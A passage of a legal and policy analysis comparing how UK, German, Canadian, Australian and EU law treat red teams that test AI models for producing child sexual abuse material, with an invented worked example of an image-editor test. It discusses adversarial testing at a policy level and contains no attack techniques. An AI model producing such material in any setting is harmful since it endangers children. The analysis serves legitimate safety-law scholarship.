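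The Act provides only for a defence, although the memorandum's description of authorised testers as "not caught by" the offences suggests an exemption. The regulations will have to specify whether a tester must prove the defence or only raise it, leaving the prosecution to disprove it. A prosecutor is unlikely to charge someone who holds a current authorisation and has kept to its terms, but an employee who might face ten years in prison would want written assurance of that.

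The table's row on breaches is probably the most important for that employee. Suppose the conditions require a tester to destroy every image within 30 days, and a forgotten backup survives for 31. The tester may have committed the full offence of possession if compliance is part of the defence, but faces a fine at worst if breach is a separate matter. The memorandum refers to testers who fail "substantially" to comply, which suggests that the Home Office had serious breaches in mind, but the Act does not require it to be lenient about small ones.

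### The offences the defence can reach

Section 112 lists offences separately for England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. For CSAM, the English list covers all five of the acts that a criminal law may forbid:

- **Making and distributing images.** The list includes the main offences under the Protection of Children Act 1978, so the regulations can close the gap that leaves a tester with a "legitimate reason" defence for keeping an image but not for making it.
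- **Possessing them.** It covers both photorealistic images and prohibited images such as drawings.
- **Holding a tool.** The new image-generator offence is on the list.
- **Holding instructions.** So is the offence of possessing a paedophile manual, which a detailed report on a failed safeguard might resemble.

The list also includes publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages over a public network. These are the English offences that can apply to sound alone, so the regulations could protect a tester whose model produces sexualised speech in a child's voice. Other entries, including extreme pornography and intimate images created or shared without consent, concern adults.

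Some related offences were missing from the official text when it was updated in August 2026. One is the new offence of making or supplying tools that fake intimate images of adults. The Home Office published police guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October. Another is possessing realistic pornography in which someone is under 16 or pretends to be. This became an offence in England and Wales on 6 November 2026, with a maximum sentence of three years, according to the Ministry of Justice's guidance, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

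The second omission affects developers who thought they were using only lawful substitutes. A proxy test may use adult pornography to check whether a model or filter recognises sexual content. If the collection includes adults playing schoolchildren, some of it may now be illegal to possess. The offence has its own defence for people with a legitimate reason, which might well cover safety work, but a careful company would remove those pictures.

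Ministers can add offences to the list by regulations. The memorandum justified this power partly on the grounds that a future Act might "inadvertently" leave the list out of date. These omissions came from the same Act, though they may have been deliberate.

### How a narrow power became a wide one

The government introduced the bill in February 2025. Its first version allowed testing only to investigate CSA image-generators. An earlier UK Government factsheet described the power as letting relevant organisations possess these generators, for example to find out what they could do. The power suited a police laboratory examining a seized model better than a company examining its own general-purpose model.

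On 12 November 2025 the government tabled amendments that replaced this power. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in the Lords, explained the change to the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). He wrote that the new power would cover other child sexual abuse harms, such as a model giving advice on grooming, along with extreme pornography and intimate images. Testing for grooming advice means testing text, which the original power was not designed for.

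The amendments also changed how the government would approve testers. Under the old clause, anyone other than the Secretary of State had to be named in the regulations, so each new tester would have needed new regulations. Now the regulations can set up a scheme that lets officials approve applicants.

Hanson wrote in his letter that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this material or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so they could not tell whether their safeguards worked. He gave the Lords much the same reasons when the amendments came up in committee on 27 November. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, he told peers that testers could be prosecuted for creating illegal images, and that the defence could help a company find weaknesses in its models and "design out harmful outputs". He promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational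 safeguards", which the Act permits but does not require.

Later in the debate, Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, spoke in support of amendments on chatbots. She welcomed the bill's measures but asked how easily the government could update them as technology changed. She cited the view of Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, that chatbots did not trigger platforms' duties over illegal content because the law does not regard software as having a mental state. If Hall is right, a company could discover through authorised testing that its chatbot produces illegal text and still have no duty under that law to fix it.

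The Scottish Parliament's committee on delegated powers objected that the Parliament could have legislated for a testing defence itself, and asked why the UK Government needed only to consult Scottish ministers instead of obtaining their consent. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records both governments' answers. The Scottish Government supported a single scheme because a separate one might delay approval of testers based in Scotland. The UK Government said that different rules in different places would create legal uncertainty and that a consent requirement could delay the defence.

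The committee replied that the two parliaments could have achieved the same consistency by coordinating their legislation. The argument for one set of rules is still strong, because a company with offices in Edinburgh and London would not want two licences for one test. The argument about speed looks weaker, because the regulations are taking so long even without a consent requirement.

### Should testing be compulsory?

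Most child-safety groups welcomed the November 2025 announcement. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said it could be "a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The IWF said it had removed 426 pieces of reported AI-related material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the measures would make AI systems "safe at the source".

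Rani Govender, policy manager for child safety online at the British children's charity NSPCC, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and that AI developers should have a legal duty to use the new provision.

This demand addresses the weakness that the Grok scandal exposed in America, since a company that would prefer not to know can still decline to apply. Section 111 cannot solve that problem, because it allows the government to protect people who test but not to require anyone to test. The government would need another Act or another regulator's powers to do that.

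Requiring every developer to generate CSAM would be a poor way to do this, though. Many more places would hold illegal images, and many small firms lack secure storage or psychological support for staff. Parliament could instead require developers of powerful image models to submit them to an authorised tester before release. That would give the NSPCC most of what it wants and concentrate the dangerous work in a few organisations. There are currently no authorised testers, however, and this approach would need enough of them to keep up with releases.

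### The position in December 2026

Sections 111 and 112 came into force automatically two months after the Act became law. Section 72, the image-generator offence for England and Wales, takes effect only on a date the Secretary of State appoints. In late August 2026 the official text still marked it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Ministers may have brought it into force since then, so anyone who holds such a tool needs to check. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice and the Scottish ministers choose the start dates for their own versions of the offence.

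The testing defence is easier to misread because the official text describes section 111 as in force, when only the power to make regulations has come into force. Under the Act, the Secretary of State "may" make them, with no deadline. The government appears not to have published draft regulations or opened a public consultation, although officials may have been discussing the conditions privately with likely testers.

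Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the defence "has yet to be implemented" but that work on it is under way. Three of the four work at the government's AI Security Institute, an obvious candidate for authorisation, so they would probably know if anyone could use the defence. A British developer that generated CSAM in a test today would therefore have only the defences that existed before the Act, and could not rely on ministers' evident wish to encourage such testing.

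### Questions the regulations will have to answer

#### Contractors

An authorisation granted to a company may or may not protect the outside workers and cloud providers it uses for testing. Ofcom's defence to the image-generator offence expressly covers people Ofcom engages and people who assist it, but section 111 has no equivalent wording. The regulations could add such wording, or the Secretary of State could name contractors in the authorisation. Freelancers working from home would be hard to fit into any scheme with serious security conditions.

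#### Foreign laboratories

Many of the most capable models belong to American companies. Section 111 does not limit authorisation to British organisations, so the Home Secretary could presumably authorise one of these companies or its London subsidiary. But the defence would apply only to offences under United Kingdom law. If a tester in London requested an image and a server in Virginia produced it, the company would have created and stored CSAM in the United States, where no such defence exists.

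The company would have to run the model on computers in Britain, and probably use British staff to examine the results. Its American engineers would also need advice on whether they could be liable for helping to plan the test. A large firm with a British office could do this, but it would have to move the weights of an unreleased model to Britain and keep them secure there. A small American developer might find it simpler to hire an authorised British tester, if one is willing to take the work.

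#### Sending results abroad

Authorised testers can share scores freely across borders. A tester in the UK could tell headquarters in California that a model produced abuse images in four of 1,000 attempts, and how that compared with the previous version. The images would have to stay in the UK, because a British defence to distributing them would not help the colleague who received them in California.

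A written account of how the safeguards failed falls somewhere in between. US federal law does not forbid instructions for making CSAM, so the California office could probably receive the account. A British developer that commissioned the test but was not itself authorised would have to consider the manuals offence. That is a strange result, because the developer needs the account to repair its model. The regulations should let the tester pass on what the developer needs.

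The list in section 112 also contains no customs offence. The Act gives Border Force new powers to make travellers unlock their devices if officers reasonably suspect them of carrying CSAM. According to the government's factsheet, a scan for images already in the police database takes about 15 seconds. The scan would find a set of known images for testing an image editor, but not newly generated pictures. The simplest condition is that no test material crosses the border.

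#### Tests of recognition

Section 111 is about what technology can create. A classifier that only scores pictures creates nothing illegal, so testing whether it recognises real abuse photographs seems to fall outside the definition. A developer could argue that the classifier is one of an image editor's safeguards, so testing it is "in connection with" testing the editor. This argument is plausible for a filter built into an editor, but much less so for a separate moderation tool.

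The same problem arises with sound. The defence could cover testing whether a model will produce an obscene recording, but perhaps not testing whether it recognises a recording of real abuse. Developers may therefore still need the police or a hotline to run recognition tests, even once the regulations are in place.

#### When permission ends

The government can provide for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, but the tester would still have the images. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the new pornography offences describes possession as "a continuing act". Without a grace period, a tester could begin committing an offence as soon as a suspension takes effect, and might have to either destroy evidence that the government wants to inspect or keep it unlawfully. The regulations could solve this by protecting the tester until an official collects the material or confirms that it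 has been destroyed.

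## Exemptions in Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Union

English law had no defence that clearly fitted AI testers, so Parliament created one. Germany, Canada and Australia each have an older, general rule that protects some professional or scientific work with CSAM. A red team could try to rely on these rules, although none of them mentions AI models. Germany also lets its police create artificial abuse images for undercover work, which is the closest existing permission to generate CSAM.

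### Professional duties in Germany

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code covers material showing children under fourteen. It punishes anyone who produces content showing an actual event, but has no matching offence for producing a realistic synthetic image that the maker does not intend to share. Schmidt (2024), in *Das Gesetz zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen bei den Besitzdelikten*, calls the treatment of realistic deepfakes a gap in the law.

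Generating such an image is normally still unlawful despite the gap, because the person who generates it also obtains and possesses it, and possessing realistic content is an offence. The offence applies to anyone who "undertakes" to obtain the material, which includes attempting to, so a tester could commit it even if the model refused.

The difference between producing and possessing is useful to testers, though. Subsection 5 exempts some professional work from the offences of possessing the material and supplying it to another person, but not from those of producing or publishing it. Generating an image may amount only to obtaining possession in Germany, which the exemption can cover, whereas in England it counts as "making" the image, which the legitimate-reason defence does not cover.

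The table applies these rules to a realistic synthetic image of a child under fourteen.

| What the tester does | Offence | Can the professional exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates the image with no plan to share it | Obtaining possession | Yes |
| Keeps it in a test log | Possession | Yes |
| Sends it to a colleague for grading | Supplying it to another person | Yes |
| Generates it in order to send it to a colleague | Producing it for supply | Subsection 5 does not mention this offence |
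| Publishes it | Dissemination | No |

The fourth row poses a problem because most red teams plan from the start to have someone check the results. A defence lawyer would argue that if sending the image to the colleague is exempt, generating it for that purpose cannot be a crime. That argument seems right, but a company would want a prosecutor's view before relying on it.

Section 184c, which covers images of fourteen- to seventeen-year-olds, is looser. Its possession offence covers only depictions of actual events, so a tester may keep a synthetic image of a fifteen-year-old but may commit an offence by supplying it to someone else. A tester could not safely rely on this distinction, because nobody can predict whether the person in a model's output will look thirteen or fifteen.

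The exemption covers only acts that serve exclusively to carry out lawful state tasks, tasks agreed with a competent state body, or official or professional duties. On 19 March 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, interpreted this narrowly in a case concerning defence lawyers, partly because the ban also protects the privacy of the children shown. According to the headnotes in the online law journal HRR-Strafrecht, the exemption can protect people outside the authorities, but someone preparing an expert report may obtain the material only if the assignment requires it.

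That reason is weaker for a wholly synthetic image, which shows no real child. Necessity is harder to show, because a prosecutor could ask why a proxy test was not enough, as an English court might after *Atkins*. A company also probably can't create a professional duty just by writing one into an employee's contract, since any company could then exempt itself. The word "exclusively" is also a problem if the company later uses the images for another purpose, such as training a commercial filter.

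An agreement with a state body would be safer. The Code does not restrict such agreements to hotlines or charities, so a police force or ministry with the right powers could in principle agree that a developer should test its models, and set conditions for the work. The developer could then show its staff an exemption before they started, and no new legislation would be needed. No German authority appears to have announced such an agreement with an AI company. An official might reasonably hesitate to sign one, because subsection 5 omits the production offences and an agreement could not extend the exemption to them.

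In 2021 Germany raised the minimum sentence for possession to one year, which made it a serious crime that prosecutors could not drop as minor. The rule also applied to people such as parents and teachers who had passed on an image to warn others. Parliament lowered the minimum sentences in June 2024 with the *Gesetz zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen des § 184b* (2024). The minimum for possession is now three months, and prosecutors can again drop minor cases. Schmidt thinks the reform should have fully restored the earlier sentencing range.

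### Police who may create abuse images

Some closed forums for abusers require newcomers to upload abuse material to enter, because the members assume that a police officer would not be allowed to do so. German police could not lawfully meet this requirement until 2020, when Parliament added what is now subsection 6 of section 184b, which lets officials produce and distribute artificial material during a criminal investigation.

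The text recommended by the legal affairs committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, sets two conditions. First, the material must not show actual events or have been made using a photograph or film of a child or juvenile. Second, investigating the case in another way must be hopeless or much more difficult.

Section 110d of the Code of Criminal Procedure adds supervision by a judge:

- A court must consent to the operation in writing and for a limited time, which it can extend.
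- The application must state that the officers involved have had comprehensive preparation.
- In an emergency the public prosecutor can consent instead, but the police must stop if the court has not agreed within three working days.

The rule also covers instructions for abusing children, which officers may need for similar undercover work. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2021), a bill from the opposition Christian Democrats, set out the current wording on this point.

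The condition about photographs has become harder to apply since 2020, because image generators learn what children look like from photographs of them. If training a model counts as using those photographs, the police could use hardly any current model that produces realistic images of people, whereas they can use most of them if only editing a particular photograph counts. The American defence for images made without using an actual minor has the same uncertainty. Counting only editing makes more sense, because the condition seems meant to ensure that the police never circulate a picture of an identifiable child, but a careful investigator would still want to know what was in the training data.

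There is little public data on how often the police do this. German states and federal prosecutors have to send the Federal Office of Justice yearly figures on telephone tapping and several other kinds of surveillance, but they don't have to report uses of section 110d. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether judges refuse many applications, or whether the images help to catch anyone.

A red team cannot use this permission, which covers only official acts in criminal investigations. But it is a good model for a testing law because it limits what the image may show, requires an explanation of why nothing else would work, and has an independent person check both beforehand. German lawmakers also accepted a greater risk than testing would create, because the police give the image to abusers, who may copy it indefinitely, while a red team could delete its images without anyone outside the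 building seeing them.

The comparison is limited because an officer needs a few images for one investigation, while a red team may generate hundreds and start again with the next model. A judge could not sensibly examine each image, so the court would have to approve a test plan with a maximum number of images. The police are also investigating a particular suspect or forum, which makes it easier to show necessity.

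### Charging the people who release a model

German developers and researchers could face charges even if they never generate an abuse image. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a user deliberately makes CSAM with someone else's model. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed a set of scenarios, then resolved their disagreements with help from computer scientists. The scenarios differed in details such as how the developer had published the model and whether it stored users' pictures.

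In their analysis, the user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. That person could be an independent developer, a researcher or, because German criminal law punishes only individuals, a company's legal representative. A conviction requires at least conditional intent, which roughly means recognising that the crime may happen and accepting it, so carelessness is not enough.

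Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore concentrate on what could prove that acceptance:

- **Safeguards.** A provider with state-of-the-art content moderation is unlikely to be liable if it brings the risk down to a tolerable level. Weak or missing safeguards suggest that the provider accepted the risk.
- **Purpose.** Advertising that a model can produce nudity may help to prove intent, and advertising CSAM would settle the matter.
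- **Terms of use.** A ban on making CSAM does not protect the provider, and a prosecutor might use it to show that the provider foresaw the danger.
- **Knowledge.** A provider that learns its service is storing or sharing CSAM must act without delay, and may become a main offender if it knowingly sells such material on.

The point about terms of use seems too harsh. A ban shows that the provider thought about abuse, but it is poor evidence that the provider accepted it. It would be more damaging if the provider had banned abuse and then ignored every report that users were breaking the ban.

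Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think the safeguards on a downloadable model must be up to date when a user downloads it, not when the researcher published it. Someone who put a model in a permanent archive in 2024 could therefore be at risk over a download in 2026, even though such archives often make files hard to change or remove. A court might reject this view, because German law generally judges intent at the time the accused acted, and the researcher acted in 2024. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also warn that a developer might remain liable after someone else has modified and republished the model, though the person who modified it last is the more likely defendant.

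This gives companies reasons both to avoid red-teaming and to do it. If a test shows that a model readily produces CSAM and the company releases the model unchanged, the test report becomes evidence that the company knew. American law gives companies a similar reason not to test. But in Germany a company that doesn't test may struggle to show that its safeguards were state of the art, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues list red-teaming among the measures that developers should use. They don't discuss whether the professional exemption would cover testers who produced CSAM while following this advice.

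Prosecution of a mainstream developer is still a remote possibility. Other German lawyers may read the statutes differently, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider. They do cite a precedent involving an internet provider, CompuServe. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of its German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because its customers had reached CSAM through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. Moving abroad would not necessarily protect a developer, since German law allows the prosecution of some CSAM offences committed elsewhere by foreigners.

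### Canada's legitimate-purpose defence

The Canadian defence is broader than the German exemption because it covers making and distributing CSAM as well as possessing it. Under section 163.1(6) of the Criminal Code, a court may not convict someone whose act had a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and did not pose an undue risk of harm to people under eighteen. Once there is some evidence for the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

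The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Katigbak* (2011). Robert Katigbak collected CSAM between 1999 and 2006, and said he was planning an art exhibition that would show exploitation from the child's point of view. The trial judge believed him and acquitted him, but the Court of Appeal replaced the acquittal with a conviction. The Supreme Court found errors in both decisions and ordered a new trial.

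The trial judge erred by considering only what Katigbak had intended. The accused must have a sincere purpose, but there must also be an objective connection between what the accused did and that purpose, and between the purpose and one of the protected fields. At trial, the parties had argued at length about how seven years of collecting could serve an exhibition.

The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the Court of Appeal's test for risk, which relied on what the community would tolerate. Judges must instead ask whether the physical or psychological harm is objectively ascertainable and poses a significant risk to children. Two of the nine judges added in a separate opinion that the harm associated with all possession of CSAM cannot be enough, because the defence would then almost never succeed. They would look for a further factor specific to the case, such as poor security or easy access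 for other people.

A well-run red team could make a respectable argument under this test. Using a written method to measure how often a model fails, and comparing versions, looks much like science. A company that generated a few images to see what happened would find it harder to claim a scientific purpose. The team would also need to explain why it kept each image, since unexplained storage weakens the connection with the purpose. Using locked-down computers and deleting images promptly would help on both parts of the test. The risk is probably highest when testers alter a photograph of a real child, because a leak could harm that child directly.

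The Supreme Court of Canada had earlier said that an older defence, based on the public good, might protect people such as researchers studying the effects of exposure to CSAM. Parliament replaced that defence in 2005, but the court's example suggests that Canadian judges do not regard research with this material as inherently suspect.

Canada offers no way to find out beforehand whether a test would be legal. The section names nobody who can approve one, so a company would learn whether its purpose was legitimate only after police had seized its computers and prosecutors had charged its staff. A favourable legal opinion would give some reassurance, but no reported Canadian decision appears to concern testing an AI model.

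### Australia's public-benefit defence

Australia does offer approval in advance, though only for research. Section 474.24 of the federal Criminal Code protects people who use the internet or telephone network to handle child abuse material if their conduct is of public benefit and does not go beyond it. The accused's motives are irrelevant, and conduct qualifies only if it is necessary for, or helps with, one of the following:

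- enforcing a law;
- monitoring compliance with a law, or investigating a breach of one;
- the administration of justice;
- scientific, medical or educational research that the minister has approved in writing.

The last of these is the obvious choice for a university that wants to measure how often image generators produce CSAM. It is less suitable for a company checking each new version of its product, because that is closer to quality control than research. A minister might still accept a continuing programme with a proper protocol. The section does not set criteria for approval or require particular security measures, so much would depend on the minister's letter. The federal government does not appear to publish a list of approvals, and no approval for testing a generative model is publicly known. The Monash University laboratory described earlier works with the Australian Federal Police,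 so some of its work could instead qualify as helping to enforce the law.

A developer might also argue that it was monitoring compliance, because Australia's online safety standards require some generative AI services to reduce the risk that people will use them to make CSAM, and a company can hardly know whether it complies without testing. The argument is consistent with the statute's wording, but Parliament probably had regulators and investigators in mind. If every company could approve its own tests this way, requiring a minister's approval for research would serve little purpose.

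Federal approval alone may not be enough, because Australian states have their own offences of producing and possessing the material. New South Wales has a separate defence for research approved by its Attorney General, so a team in Sydney might need both federal and state approval. The federal definition also covers text and sound, so a team testing a chatbot or voice model could need these approvals too.

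### The European Union

The European Union sets minimum rules on CSAM through a directive, which each member state must turn into national law. The directive in force dates from 2011 and covers realistic images as well as photographs. It requires states to punish people who produce, possess or distribute CSAM "without right". According to its preamble, this phrase allows states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, and to protect hotlines that report the material.

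A member state could therefore probably create a defence for AI testing without waiting for new EU law. The directive does not require one, though, so a company with offices in several countries might face different rules in each. States may also choose not to punish someone who makes and keeps a realistic image solely for private use, provided that no real CSAM was used to make it and there is no risk of its spreading. Testing by a company is unlikely to count as private use.

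In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a recast, a new version of the whole directive. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position that December, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2025, allowing negotiations on a joint text to begin. The new version does not appear to have taken effect, and member states will need time to write it into national law after it is adopted.

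The Commission's proposal would give organisations that fight child sexual abuse in the public interest, such as hotlines, firmer protection if a national authority has authorised them. This would help them receive and analyse reports, but the proposal does not permit generating CSAM to test a model. Parliament also wanted to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. That wording would affect testers in much the same way as the British image-generator offence.

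Changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, have moved faster. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council announced a deal on amendments that include a ban on AI systems for generating CSAM or sexual images of people without their consent. As announced, the ban covers systems offered for that purpose and systems whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent them from generating such material. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

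The part about reasonable measures gives developers a strong reason to test, because a company that has never tried to defeat its own safeguards will struggle to show that they are reasonable. The Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially for systemic risks. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think that the Act's risk assessments should identify CSAM as a danger, and that German prosecutors could use a provider's compliance or non-compliance as evidence of its intent.

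The amended Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so a red team that produced CSAM with an unreleased model should not breach the Act's own ban. But the Act does not give testers the protection they most need, because national offences would still apply, including section 184b for the tester in Munich. The Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision, have the same limit. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith can avoid administrative fines under the Act, but the authority cannot promise that prosecutors will not charge the testers.

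## The same tests under each arrangement

In this invented example, a company is about to release an image editor. It runs 1,000 automated tests, each starting from a synthetic picture of a clothed child, and 12 of the outputs are prohibited images. Software flags 30 outputs as suspicious, including those 12, and a reviewer opens all 30. The company keeps a log and wants an outside contractor to check the reviewer's decisions. It also wants to know how the underlying model responds to 500 known abuse images and to 50 recordings in which actors play an adult threatening a child.

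With 12 failures in 1,000, the true failure rate is probably between 0.6% and 2.1%, and any rate in that range is too high for release. Whether the company broke the law to get this result depends on the country, and the answer can differ between steps of the testing. We first assume that the staff, servers and contractor are all in the same country.

### From obtaining the files to deleting them

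#### Obtaining the inputs

The synthetic pictures are harmless and should be lawful everywhere, but the recordings need more care. Australia's federal definition of child abuse material includes text and sound, so a lawyer should read the scripts before the actors see them. German law also covers sound, but possessing a recording is an offence only if it reproduces a real or realistic event. The company could probably keep such recordings under American and English law.

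The 500 abuse images are much harder to obtain. An American developer is not allowed to collect them, and the British testing defence might not help, because it concerns what a technology can create, not what it can recognise. In both countries the company would have to take its model to a custodian. The IWF's agreement with prosecutors mentions training the IWF's own classifiers but not testing other people's models, though its list of uses is not exhaustive. NCMEC would have to make the strained argument that the test was part of running the CyberTipline or identifying victims.

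A German company could in principle hold the images itself if a state body had agreed the task with it. In Australia, the obvious place to run the tests is the laboratory that Monash University shares with the federal police, which runs researchers' code where the images are held.

#### Generating the 12 images

Automating the tests is no defence, because somebody started them knowing what the editor might produce, even though no employee was watching when it produced the images.

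American law gives the tester very little protection. Twelve images are more than the two the possession defence allows. The defence for images made without an actual minor might apply, since the starting pictures were synthetic, but the tester would have to prove it, and the model probably learned from photographs of real children. In Britain, the regulations could protect the tester completely if the authorisation covers this model and this kind of test. Until those regulations exist, the tester has only the defence IWF analysts use, and would have to prove that making the images was necessary.

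The German professional exemption could cover generating the images for the company's own use, but this company planned from the start to send them to a contractor, so a prosecutor could call the generation production for supply. Oddly, a company that had made no plans to check its results would be in a better position.

An Australian minister can approve research, but a check on a product just before release looks more like quality control than research. The company would also need protection from liability for the state offences. Hotlines could not easily run the check instead, because NCMEC's immunity does not seem to cover it and the IWF's legal position is uncertain.

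#### Viewing them

The reviewer does not know which of the 30 flagged files are illegal until they appear on the screen. In England, deliberately displaying an image makes a new copy, so the 12 images can lead to 24 acts of making before anyone decides to keep one. The regulations should therefore protect the reviewer as well as the tester. American federal law separately punishes knowingly accessing CSAM with intent to view it. Under the German and Australian rules, the same duty or approval that covers the tester would need to cover the reviewer.

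A hotline analyst is much safer at this step, because opening a suspicious file to find out what it shows is the analyst's job.

#### Logging the results

The company may record "12 failures in 1,000" in any of these countries, but it faces restrictions on keeping the pictures. An American company with a public service must probably report them to NCMEC and then preserve them for a year, with access limited to a few people. Its report might name the tester. A German company can keep them only while they solely serve the professional duty, so reusing them to train a commercial filter could end the exemption. An Australian company would have to show that keeping each picture was still of public benefit.

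The British regulations could set any period. The IWF's two-year limit is one precedent, but a red team could probably manage with a few weeks, since it can rerun the tests on the repaired editor.

#### Sharing with the contractor

An American provider may share reported images only with NCMEC and law enforcement, or in response to legal process, so it cannot give them to the contractor. In Britain the contractor would need its own authorisation, unless the regulations extend the company's authorisation to contractors. In Germany the company's exemption would not automatically give the contractor a professional duty. An Australian approval would have to cover the contractor too, because the federal offences include sending the files over the internet.

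Hotlines have partly solved this problem. NCMEC can designate vendors, and the IWF keeps its images on site and lets some outsiders view them there. The company could likewise have the contractor view the files in a locked room on its premises. The files would then stay in the building, but the contractor would still need permission to view them.

#### Deleting everything

By now the 12 images may exist in the test log, an automatic backup and the contractor's files, for a total of 36 copies. Under English law, a person still possesses a deleted image if they can retrieve it. An American company, by contrast, must not destroy the copies it is preserving. The German and Australian rules set no timetable for testers, so a company following them would have to delete the images as soon as its reason for keeping them ended, and be able to prove that it had.

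### What each arrangement provides

| | Hotlines | American developers | British authorised testers | German professionals | Australian researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has permission | Hotline staff, and NCMEC's designated vendors | Nobody for testing; providers for reporting | Anyone the government approves | People with an official or professional duty, or a task agreed with the state | People doing approved research; others may qualify by helping to enforce the law |
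| Who gives it | Congress for NCMEC; prosecutors and police reassure the IWF | Congress | The Secretary of State | The Criminal Code, or a state body by agreement | A federal minister, and sometimes a state one |
| For which acts | Receiving, viewing and grading existing images | Reporting and preserving images | Testing what a technology can create | Possessing and supplying, but not producing or publishing | Acts of public benefit, under the federal offences |
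| Conditions | Secure storage, limited access, deletion | Secure storage, limited access | Not yet written | The act must serve only the duty or task | The act must not go beyond the public benefit |
| Outside inspection | Regular for the IWF; yearly security audits for NCMEC's vendors | None for tests | Promised, but with no details | None specified | Depends on the approval |
| Effect abroad | None | None | None | None | None |

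The last row matters to any international company. If the reviewer is in London, the server in Virginia and the contractor in Sydney, the company needs legal protection in three countries for the same 12 images.

The row on inspection is the best argument against simply copying the hotlines' permission. Outsiders trust the IWF partly because of safeguards such as visits from a retired judge, compulsory counselling and a network that analysts cannot easily copy from. The law requires little of this, so a company could receive the same legal protection without doing any of it.

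In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK Government promised a group of experts in AI and child safety who would help design safeguards against leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing. The group's advice will matter a great deal because the Act leaves ministers to set the conditions.

### Removing images and creating them

A hotline is permitted to handle abuse images because they already exist. *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026) describes the Internet Watch Foundation's work as assessing and grading abuse material and securing its removal. If an analyst does the job well, fewer copies remain online. The invented company, by contrast, started with no prohibited images and finished with 12.

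The hotline's permission is easy to justify for each image, but a red team can justify its images only by what it does afterwards. If the company files the results away and releases the editor anyway, the 12 images served no purpose. Permission for testing should therefore come with a duty to act on the results, which a hotline's permission doesn't need.

The difference does not settle the question, because some bodies are already allowed to create this material. German police are allowed to produce artificial abuse images to enter closed forums, and Kale and colleagues say that police can lawfully assess what AI models can generate. The *Online Safety Act 2023* also gave Ofcom, a British civilian regulator, a defence to the offence of making indecent photographs of children when its work requires it. The defence covers Ofcom's staff and people it engages.

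Ofcom is a poor model for a technology company because it has a public function and no product to sell. The precedent supports giving permission to a named body with a defined task, which is also how hotlines work. It gives much less support to a general right to test.

### Would testing prevent more than it creates?

The main argument for allowing the tests is that they could prevent far more images than they create. Continuing with invented figures, suppose abusers make 100,000 requests to the finished editor in a year. They would get 1,200 images at a failure rate of 1.2%, but 100 if the company repairs the editor and the rate falls to 0.1%. The test created 12 images, and another 1,000 attempts to check the repair would create about one more.

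Many of the abusers would switch to another model. Even if nine in ten of the images they could no longer make with this model came from another one, the repair would still prevent 110 images, over eight times the 13 that the tests created. The company can also destroy its test images, while an abuser may share an image with people who copy it for years.

One thing this arithmetic leaves out is what the company could have learned lawfully. If a proxy test would have exposed the same weakness, the 13 prohibited images prevented no more harm than that test would have.

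The second is how many companies would be testing. If 20 companies each tested 20 versions a year and got 12 images each time, they would create 4,800 images a year. The UK Government reports that the IWF counted 5,560 AI-generated abuse images and videos in the first ten months of 2025. The IWF's count includes only what analysts found, and most companies should do better after their first failure, but testing on this scale would still produce a substantial amount of CSAM.

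Companies could reduce the number considerably by stopping early. An editor with a failure rate of 1.2% would produce its third prohibited image after about 250 attempts on average. From that result, the company could estimate that the true rate was very roughly between 0.3% and 3%. This estimate is crude, but it is enough to decide that the editor needs more work. A regulator could make stopping after three failures a condition of permission, and allow a longer run only for a version the company believes it has fixed.

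The argument from scale also depends on the kind of model. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open-source models, which users can download and modify. The company in the example can repair an editor that runs on its own servers, and the repair reaches every user. A developer of open models has to find the weakness before release, because it cannot recall the copies. But a good result on the original version is little evidence of how a modified version would behave. Testing for that would mean customising the model for abuse, which needs a wider permission and would probably create more images.

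### Real children's likenesses

Mai and colleagues point out that generating a new image can itself revictimise someone. This is clearest when the image shows a child who has already been abused. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said that AI let criminals victimise survivors "all over again with just a few clicks". In the same statement, the IWF welcomed the testing defence, so it evidently sees the danger to survivors as a reason to permit careful testing.

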